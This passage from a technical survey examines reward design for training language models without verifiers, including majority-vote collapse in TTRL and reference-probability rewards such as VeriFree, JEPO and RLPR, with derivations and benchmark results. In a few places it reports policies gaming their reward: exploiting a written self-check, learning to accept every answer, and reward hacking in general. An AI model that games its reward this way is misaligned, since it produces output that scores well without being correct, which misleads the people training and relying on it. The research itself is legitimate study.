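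Self-judging can catch mistakes that these rewards miss, because a written judgement can include a calculation that the original answer left out. A vote measures only how common an answer is, and a confidence reward measures only the policy's confidence. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match, so it works for the ball's acceleration but not for four letters to a friend.

Voting can give mostly correct rewards even when it picks the wrong answer. Suppose two of eight answers agree on a wrong result, and the other six are each wrong in a different way. The shared result wins the vote, so the two answers that gave it wrongly earn 1, but the other six correctly earn 0, and six of the eight rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right.

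The policy can still learn the wrong thing when reward accuracy is high. In the example, GRPO gives the two agreeing answers an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training reinforces only a wrong result. If that result later appears in six of the eight answers and the other two are still wrong, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, while the share of correct rewards falls from 75% to 25%.

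### Early gains and later collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this process leads. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of giving the majority answer. If training fully optimised the voting reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, measured from the current policy, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

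This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, applying it three times raises a probability of 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training steps make only part of this change, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. In a check on four mathematics problems, the majority answer started with 7 to 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

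A KL penalty measured from the original model should limit this process to a single multiplication by $e^{1/\beta}$. At the $\beta$ of 0.005 that He and colleagues tried, that factor is $e^{200}$, which is too large to be a practical limit. In their experiment, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Their main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with the known answers, and sometimes better. Then the true scores fell while the measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The most stable settings He and colleagues found delayed the collapse until around step 1,000.

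They compared five rewards, which failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetition |
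| Token-level entropy | Probability concentrated on a few next words | Repetition |

The short answers arise because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the text gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short texts but favors repetitive ones, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict and raises the average.

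He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable with such rewards and that tuning affects only when it happens, though some of their runs stayed stable. Training with self-certainty was stable under several settings but brought little improvement. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout the run, whereas the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40. The starting model evidently matters a great deal, although the more stable one might also have collapsed in a longer run.

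They also excluded self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues, so their results don't show that written self-judgement must collapse. In a separate experiment, they had small Qwen3 models check their own Countdown solutions in writing. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the check, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true score kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

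### Why small test-time sets can still improve

TTRL usually trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The small size of the set seems to explain much of why this run improved while others collapsed. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of their data, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the smallest set also moved the policy much less from its starting distribution. They suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others.

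Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when the majority votes are wrong. One run used 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Training made the model more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems rose. The wrong answers can't have taught it the right mathematics, so it presumably gained from something more general, such as giving more consistent answers.

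This kind of transfer may also explain how TTRL can beat the vote it learns from. If training only made the model more certain of its original majority answers, it could never become more accurate than those answers. He et al. found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers, taken from 1,024 samples per question, were right 50.8% of the time, while single answers after TTRL were right 68.1%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training, which the theory of sharpening assumes cannot happen.

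The size of the gain is uncertain. Their 68.1%, on a test they also describe as AIME 2024, is hard to reconcile with the 40.2% reported for the same model and method. Gupta and Joshi warn that AIME 2024 and another common test may have been in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, in which case a crude reward could help the model reproduce memorized solutions.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained by majority vote in which average accuracy stayed level or rose. Across the three, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

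## Reference-probability rewards: definitions and derivations

Reference-probability rewards measure the probability a model assigns to the reference answer given the policy's reasoning. They need a known answer but no judge or rule checker. They depend on which answer is right, unlike the voting and confidence rewards of the previous section, which a policy can raise by growing more certain of a wrong answer.

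### Reading off a probability

The policy receives a question $x$ and writes a chain of reasoning $z$. A program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would go, and a language model reads the combined text. The probability of the whole reference is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x,z) = \prod_{t} \pi(y^*_t \mid x,z,y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the reference before token $t$.

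In the ball question, the reference is "9.8 m/s² downwards". The model might give this reference a probability of 0.5 after a chain based on gravity acting on the ball throughout its flight, and 0.01 after a chain ending in zero acceleration. The first chain gets the higher reward, although nothing has checked its reasoning.

The model reads the reference in one pass and generates no text, so the calculation takes little compute. *NOVER* (2025), which describes one such method, reports that the calculation takes about 5% of the training time.

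The join between the reasoning and the reference answer needs care because a closing bracket just before the answer can form a different token depending on the character that follows it. If the program cuts the text after the bracket, it may score the reference after a sequence of tokens that the policy never wrote. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the text before the bracket instead, and found that training was unstable when they did not.

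### Which model supplies the probability

In three of the best-known methods, VeriFree, JEPO and RLPR, the policy supplies the probability of the reference answer. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the policy can make the reference more probable only by making other answers less probable, and it then becomes more likely to write the reference. This prevents the always-yes collapse described in the previous section, in which a model that judged its own answers learned to accept every answer.

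However, the policy can do this either by learning to reason its way to the answer or by memorizing the answers to the training questions, in which case the reasoning no longer matters.

Scoring with a frozen copy of the starting model rules out the second way, because only the text of the reasoning can change the score. But the copy falls behind as the policy learns, so reasoning that helps the policy may not help the copy. *NOVER* describes a compromise, a separate scoring model whose weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's every 100 training steps.

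### VeriFree: the chance of an exact match

Ordinary training with a rule checker samples both a chain and an answer $y$, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference. Zhou and colleagues start from the average of this reward and work out the average over answers exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big].$$

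Only the reference's term in the sum is nonzero, so VeriFree's reward is $p(z)$ itself, the probability that the policy's answer would exactly match the reference after it writes the chain $z$. The objective is the same as with the rule checker, but the policy no longer has to write an answer.

Computing the reference's probability directly, instead of sampling an answer, also removes some noise from the reward. Suppose the policy writes two chains equally often, and the reference has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. If the policy samples an answer, the reward is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The direct reward is 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16. The difference of 0.09 comes from sampling the answer, for example when a wrong answer follows a good chain.

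The law of total variance gives the general result:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sampled}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}(\text{sampled} \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\text{direct}).$$

The first term on the right is an average of variances, so it can't be negative, and the direct reward never has the larger variance. Zhou and colleagues prove the same for the gradient, which the algorithm uses. If every chain makes the answer either certain to be right or certain to be wrong, the first term is zero and the two variances are equal.

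The two gradients also have the same average, but this would not hold exactly if the algorithm divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. VeriFree instead uses a leave-one-out advantage, which is the chain's reward minus the average reward of the other chains for the same question.

### The assumption of one correct wording

The derivation treats an answer as correct only if it repeats the reference exactly. Suppose the reference is "9.8 m/s² downwards" and, after a good chain of thought, the policy writes that 30% of the time, "g, towards the ground" 60% of the time, and something wrong 10% of the time. A reader who knows physics would accept 90% of these answers, but VeriFree's reward is 0.3.

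An underestimate does harm only when it varies between chains, since only differences between chains matter. It can vary with a chain's wording. A chain that calculates with the symbol $g$ makes the numerical reference less probable than one that calculates with 9.8, so it gets a lower reward for equally good physics. To get a cleaner and smaller dataset, Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. This probably also reduces the problem, because short answers can be worded in fewer ways. They also tried adding equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics questions, which helped slightly.

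*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) relaxes the assumption. The policy writes its own answer, and the reward is the expected probability that the model would produce the reference given that answer. If the policy writes "g, towards the ground", a model that has learned the value of $g$ should still assign a fairly high probability to "9.8 m/s² downwards". The reward depends on how well the model recognises equivalent answers, much the same ability a judge needs.

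### The log-probability reward and its two gradients

Another option is to use $\log p(z)$ as the reward. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) describes an early version and calls it a "self-reward", although the policy doesn't judge anything and the reference comes from outside the model. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining also teaches models to raise the log-probability of existing text.

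When the policy supplies the probability, the reward changes with the parameters $\theta$, and the gradient needs an extra term. The expected reward is $\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,R_\theta(z)$. Applying the product rule, and writing $\nabla \pi_\theta$ as $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[R_\theta(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,R_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\,\big].$$

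With $R_\theta(z) = \log p(z)$ this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\underbrace{\log p(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reinforces reasoning}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)}_{\text{supervised training}}\,\big].$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours chains that make the reference more probable. The second is ordinary supervised training, which teaches the policy to write the reference after the chain it has just produced. If the policy wrote no reasoning, only the second term would remain.

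VeriFree's gradient has the same two parts. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, its supervised part has a weight of $p(z)$, whereas the log-probability reward always gives that part a weight of 1. Suppose the policy reasons that the ball has zero acceleration, and the reference then has a probability of 0.01. The log-probability reward trains the policy at full strength to write "9.8 m/s² downwards" after that reasoning, while VeriFree does so at 1% of the strength. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this full-strength training teaches a policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

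The small weight becomes a disadvantage when every chain gives the reference a very low probability. If one chain gives it a probability of $10^{-6}$ and another gives it $10^{-8}$, VeriFree's rewards differ by about a millionth, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues expect almost no learning. The log-probabilities differ by 4.6, which is more than the difference between the log-probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge VeriFree's tiny difference, along with any noise in it, but the supervised part would stay negligible.

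### JEPO: averaging before taking the logarithm

With the log-probability reward, one bad chain can outweigh a good one. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) want to maximise $\log \mathbb{E}_z[p(z)]$, the logarithm of the reference's probability averaged over all the chains the policy might write, but a finite sample of chains doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The log-probability reward instead maximises $\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(z)]$, which is a lower bound on the original objective by Jensen's inequality.

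Two chains with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 show how large the gap can be:

$$\log\frac{0.5+0.01}{2} = \log 0.255 = -1.37, \qquad \frac{\log 0.5 + \log 0.01}{2} = \frac{-0.69-4.61}{2} = -2.65.$$

A policy that writes these chains equally often produces the reference 25.5% of the time. Exponentiating the mean log-probability gives only 7%, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero and the chain with the low probability pulls the mean down. The two values are equal only if every chain gives the reference the same probability.

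JEPO narrows the gap by sampling $G$ chains and using the logarithm of their mean probability,

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} p(z_i)\Big),$$

as one reward for the whole group. On average, this gets closer to the true value as $G$ grows. Tang and colleagues used four chains.

Because the chains share one reward, JEPO isolates each chain's contribution by subtracting the same quantity calculated without that chain. With the two chains above, the good one gets −1.37 − log 0.01 = +3.24, and the bad one gets −1.37 − log 0.5 = −0.67. The log-probability reward with a leave-one-out average would give them +3.91 and −3.91. JEPO therefore pushes the good chain's probability up much more strongly than it pushes the bad chain's probability down.

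The supervised part changes as well. The gradient of the log of the mean is

$$\nabla_\theta \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_i p(z_i)\Big) = \sum_i \frac{p(z_i)}{\sum_j p(z_j)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(z_i),$$

so the good chain gets 98% of the weight and the bad one 2%. This largely answers Zhou and colleagues' objection, which they direct at the version with a single chain. If all the chains are poor, the weights still add up to one, so JEPO also keeps learning where VeriFree would stall.

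### RLPR: the mean token probability

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of the token probabilities with their mean:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,z,y^*_{<t}).$$

A single improbable token brings the product of the token probabilities close to zero, even if the model merely gave a synonym a higher probability. The same token can lower the mean by at most 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

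Some references are also easy to guess without any reasoning. RLPR therefore calculates a second score $r'$ for the reference placed directly after the question, and uses the difference, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\big).$$

All chains for a question share the same $r'$, and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, so subtracting $r'$ changes the advantages within a group only because RLPR sets negative rewards to zero. Every chain that scores below $r'$ therefore gets the same reward. For example, if four chains score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the score without reasoning is 0.5, the rewards become 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages change from +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

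Without such a limit, a baseline of this kind cancels completely. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use a related reward earlier in training, where a model thinks before predicting the next token of ordinary text. They subtract the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model assigns to the token without thinking, and argue that the copy's lag helps prevent reward hacking. But every thought in a group has the same baseline, and their algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward, so the baseline can't affect the update.

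In RLPR, Yu and colleagues also drop questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, because GRPO would magnify trivial differences between those rewards. They can't instead drop the questions that the policy always or never solves, because a continuous reward has no obvious line between solved and unsolved. The threshold for standard deviation follows a moving average of recent values, since a fixed one could become too strict or too loose as the policy improves.

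RLPR treats the reward as a fixed number and leaves out the supervised term. The update covers both the reasoning and the answer the policy generates, although the reward doesn't depend on that answer. Right and wrong answers that follow the same reasoning get the same advantage, so their effects on the update cancel on average and the useful signal comes from the reasoning.

### The formulas on the same tokens

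Yu and colleagues illustrate their choice with a three-token reference. After one chain its tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and after another 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9:

| Reward | (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| JEPO, shared by the two chains | −3.97 | −3.97 |
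| JEPO, after subtracting the other chain's score | −0.51 | +1.10 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR, before subtraction) | 0.537 | 0.550 |

The small change in the first token's probability multiplies VeriFree's reward by five but raises the mean by only 2.5%. In a GRPO group with only these two chains, probability, log-probability and mean would all give the same advantages, −1 and +1. The choice matters in larger groups, where the formulas space the chains differently and can reverse their order. For example, a third chain with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9 has a lower product than the second chain, at 0.0081, but a higher mean, at 0.603.

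Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens does not change GRPO's advantages, because all chains for a question share the same reference. In an algorithm that keeps the scale of the rewards, the division reduces the influence of questions with long answers.

None of these formulas can distinguish an unexpected word from an unexpected fact. Suppose the reference answer "9.8 m/s² downwards" has four tokens, and only the last one gives the direction. A correct chain that would have answered "g, towards the ground" might give them probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. A chain that wrongly concludes "upwards" might give 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02. Both chains have a product of 0.017 and a mean of 0.72, so a formula that reduces the penalty for different wording also reduces the penalty for the wrong direction.

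### VR-CLI, NOVER and Direct Reasoning Optimization

For a long reference, the product of the token probabilities is too close to zero to be useful. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses whole book chapters as references, so it works with perplexity, the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The two chains in the table have perplexities of 5.4 and 3.2.

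In their method, VR-CLI, the policy reads information about a story and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the real next chapter, with and without the plan, and the reward depends on the percentage improvement:

$$I = 100 \times \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x, \text{plan})}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\Big).$$

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.7%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for 2% or more. These thresholds are low because a plan can help only a little in predicting the exact words of a chapter. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter slightly less predictable on average. Gurung and Lapata assume that a plan which makes the author's chapter more predictable will also help the model write a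 better chapter of its own.

*NOVER* also uses perplexity, but changes the scoring model, as described above, and converts scores into ranks. For questions with an objectively correct answer, only the chain with the lowest perplexity receives a reward. For open-ended questions, four chains would receive 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in rank order. Ranks prevent an extreme perplexity from distorting the update, but they discard the size of the differences, as win rates do in pairwise judging.

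NOVER adjusts perplexity for the length of the reasoning in an unusual way. It divides the average log-probability by $1 + \log|z|$, where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens, before taking the exponential. This favours long chains. A chain of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.00 has an adjusted perplexity of 1.20, while one of 1,000 tokens with a worse average of −1.15 has a lower, and so better, adjusted perplexity of 1.16. A separate efficiency reward favours shorter chains by counting how many other chains in the group are both longer and worse.

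*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights of the tokens. In a long reference, the probability of most tokens barely changes with the policy's reasoning, and typically only 2 to 3% of tokens depend on it. In one example, the policy had to revise a paragraph after a section of a paper had moved. One reasoning chain worked out the new order and another gave up, but the chain that gave up had the higher total token score because the better chain made a section number less probable.

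Their method, DRO, scores the reference after every chain in a group and measures the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each reference token's probability across the chains. Tokens that vary more get more weight:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\pi(y^*_j \mid x,z_i,y^*_{<j}),\,\lambda_{\text{low}},\,\lambda_{\text{high}}\big).$$

Clipping replaces any probability outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With limits of 0.05 and 0.85, roughly where Xu and colleagues place the uninformative tokens, the two chains in the table tie at about 0.53. DRO therefore ignores the change from 0.01 to 0.05.

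The weights stay within a fairly narrow range. The standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, and Xu and colleagues set $\omega$ between 1 and 2, so no token gets more than $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a token whose probability never varies. Clipping may therefore contribute as much as the weights do. They also list VeriFree's reward as an average of log-probabilities, but it is the plain probability, so their comparison tests a different formula from VeriFree's.

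DRO also tries to filter out groups in which every answer is bad. In the revision task, some groups contained no real revision, but GRPO still reinforced the answers with the highest rewards. A model therefore writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each question. Training skips a group unless every criterion is met by at least one answer and each answer in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria. DRO uses the criteria only for this filtering, not to compute the reward.

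All these methods give a whole reasoning chain one score, even if it contains both useful steps and mistakes. *GeneralThinker* (Park, 2026) starts from a similar reward, then adjusts the advantage of each reasoning token, giving more weight to tokens that fit the reference answer better.

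## Where reference-probability rewards succeed and fail

When the reference answer is short, rewarding a policy for the probability of that answer works about as well as using a rule checker or a trained judge, and sometimes better. But with proofs and other long references, most of these rewards have led policies to stop reasoning altogether.

### RLPR and VeriFree on general questions

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from many subjects. They tested it on four general and three mathematical benchmarks, including TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems to scientific problems, and Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

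| Training reward | Average of seven tests | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Trained judge (General-Reasoner) | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Rule checker | 52.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| RLPR | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

RLPR scored highest, but a policy trained on the same questions with a rule checker scored within a point of it. The gap was larger with Llama 3.1 8B (42.3 against 38.5) and smaller with Gemma 2 2B (26.0 against 25.3). The comparison with General-Reasoner is less controlled, because Yu and colleagues used a filtered version of its training questions.

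The choice of formula changed scores by far more than these gaps. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability with the product of the token probabilities, the TheoremQA score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 and the Minerva score from 56.5 to 34.2, both below the starting model's scores. VeriFree also uses the product, but only with very short references.

In experiments by its developers, Zhou and colleagues, VeriFree matched or beat training with General-Reasoner's judge, though it lost to the judge in a rival team's experiments. Zhou and colleagues started from Qwen3 models and tested them on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the judge. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% with 4 billion parameters, and 46.9% and 47.0% with 1.7 billion.

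Differences in set-up probably explain some of this. Yu and colleagues used a different starting model. In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, they also found that VeriFree was sensitive to the wording of the training prompt. With one prompt, its average score had dropped 8 points by step 400, while RLPR's scores stayed similar with all three prompts they tried.

### How well the reward separates right from wrong

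Yu and colleagues also compared the reward with human judgements. They used another team's model to sample eight answers to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical questions, and had people mark each answer right or wrong. From these labels they computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reward ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong answer to the same question, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

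For example, suppose two right answers to the ball question get rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones get 0.5 and 0.1. The right answer has the higher reward in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75.

Gupta and Joshi report that the mean token probability reached an AUC of about 0.90 on the general questions, compared with 0.69 for General-Reasoner's judge and 0.61 for a rule checker. Mathematics left little room for improvement, since the rule checker already scored 0.95 and the judge 0.92.

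A checker that can only accept or reject answers, and that accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, has an AUC of $(1+t-f)/2$. A rule checker that accepts no wrong answers and has an AUC of 0.61 therefore accepts only 22% of the right ones. Ma and colleagues found the same in their much larger sample, so the low AUC for rules is believable despite the small number of questions.

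The AUC is a good measure for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question. But the answers in this test came from a model that had not trained on the reward, so the result doesn't show how well the reward would rank answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to increase it.

### Comparing the formulas on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, using the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For short answers, they trained the models on two sets of math problems, MATH (about 7,000) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They sampled 32 reasoning chains per question and averaged the results of two runs.

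Each cell below gives two accuracies. The first is for greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, and the second is for sampling, where it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (exact match) | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
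| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |

Every variant roughly matched or beat the binary reward under greedy decoding, but under sampling the two log-probability rewards scored about 7 to 13 points below it.

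The difference comes from the logarithm. Raising the reference's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the log-probability as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. A policy trained on this reward therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. Greedy decoding still returns the right answer as long as that answer is the most probable, but sampling will sometimes return one of the others.

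The same tendency makes the policy less confident when it is wrong. On MATH, the Llama model's perplexity on the reference answers was 2.2 after training on log-probability, 7.1 after training on probability and 13.9 after training on the binary reward. The better reward depends on how people will use the model.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO only with groups of four chains. With greedy decoding, they saw no strong difference between JEPO and the simpler log-probability reward, and concluded that JEPO wasn't worth the extra complexity. With sampling, though, JEPO was 3.5 to 6.2 points more accurate in all four settings. This fits JEPO's formula, which penalises a single bad chain much less than the log-probability reward does.

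Piao and Park's experiments with GeneralThinker extend the comparison beyond mathematics. They trained a Qwen2.5 model three times on the same 21,204 questions, using a binary reward, a log-probability reward, and GeneralThinker, which adds token-level adjustments to the log-probability reward. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model averaged 34.6% with the binary reward, 36.4% with the log-probability reward and 37.0% with GeneralThinker. On seven tests of mathematics and science, it averaged 31.5% with either the binary or the log-probability reward and 34.0% with GeneralThinker.

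The log-probability reward thus helped on general questions and made no difference in mathematics and science. More than half of GeneralThinker's lead in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a competition test on which a 10-point gain means four more problems solved, so the lead is less reliable than it looks. Without tight limits on the token adjustments, the general average fell to 34.3%, slightly below the average with the binary reward. In the best version, the adjustment changes a token's advantage by at most 10%.

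### Long references

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests with written responses. No program can check such answers, so they measured how well each trained model predicted references it had not seen. Lower perplexity is better. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning tokens | Requests, perplexity | Requests, reasoning tokens |
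|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

When the reward was the plain probability of the reference answer, the model learned nothing about proofs and its predictions got worse on everyday requests. At the starting model's perplexity, a 300-token proof has a probability of around $10^{-168}$, so the rewards for all chains of thought are practically zero.

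The other rewards lowered perplexity, but only to the level of supervised training, which teaches the model to write the reference straight after the question. The reasoning almost vanished, since formatting takes up about five of the chain's nine tokens. With no reasoning left, only the supervised term of the log-probability gradient remains, so the reinforcement learning becomes, in effect, supervised training.

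The Qwen model's reasoning on proofs also shrank, from 226 tokens to 5, with the log-probability reward. On short mathematical answers, log-probability rewards shortened the reasoning early in training, but it then recovered.

### Why the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the decline to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions and found that, for a given question, longer chains tended to make the reference less probable. The model also predicted a proof better when it came directly after the question than when it followed the model's own reasoning. Shorter chains therefore earned more reward from the first training step.

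This doesn't explain why the reasoning never came back. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short chains of thought. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the model worse at predicting the reference answers. They also tried a warm start, in which the model first practised writing reference answers after its own chains of thought. The reasoning then settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but the final result only matched supervised training.

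They offer two further explanations. Long chains may be slower to improve because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. If so, the penalty for short chains should have helped, and it didn't. Or the model may reason internally while it writes a long answer, whereas an answer of a few tokens leaves no room for that. These experiments didn't test this.

The scoring method alone may make reasoning nearly useless. When the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, it is given the first nine lines of the reference. Those lines already contain most of the reasoning, so a chain of thought written beforehand can add little. The discarded reasoning might still have been valuable to a model that had to write the whole proof itself.

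Tang and colleagues got a different result with JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source, and both predicted unseen proofs better than models given supervised training. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, these runs were about ten times longer than their own and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. The benefit of reasoning may take that long to appear.

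The 70-billion-parameter model learned much more slowly when Tang and colleagues removed the supervised term or reduced it to 1% of its strength. They suggest that a chain of thought written before a proof is only a rough outline, so the model still has to learn to turn it into a full proof.

JEPO kept its advantage when both methods had made the same number of passes over the training data, but each JEPO pass takes far more compute because it generates four chains of thought for every proof. Tang and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted existing proofs. They did not test whether the models could write correct new ones, so it remains unclear whether the models got better at proving things.

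### Right answers in other words

Reference-probability rewards mainly produce false negatives, whereas an LLM judge's most damaging errors are often false positives. The rewards are too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference, such as "g, towards the ground", so over many updates the policy shifts towards the reference's wording. This is a minor problem in physics, but it could be a serious one for a letter of advice, because the reference is only one of many good letters.

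Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to reduce this pressure with a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Let $r(y^*)$ be the mean token probability of the reference after a chain, and $r(y)$ that of the answer the policy actually wrote. The reward is

$$0.99\,r(y^*) + 0.01\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\,0\big),$$

with the bonus paid only if $\Delta$ is at most a tenth of $r(y^*)$. If the reference scores 0.80 and the policy's answer scores 0.75, $\Delta$ is 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.08, so the policy gets the bonus. The idea is that an answer almost as probable as the reference is likely to be right too.

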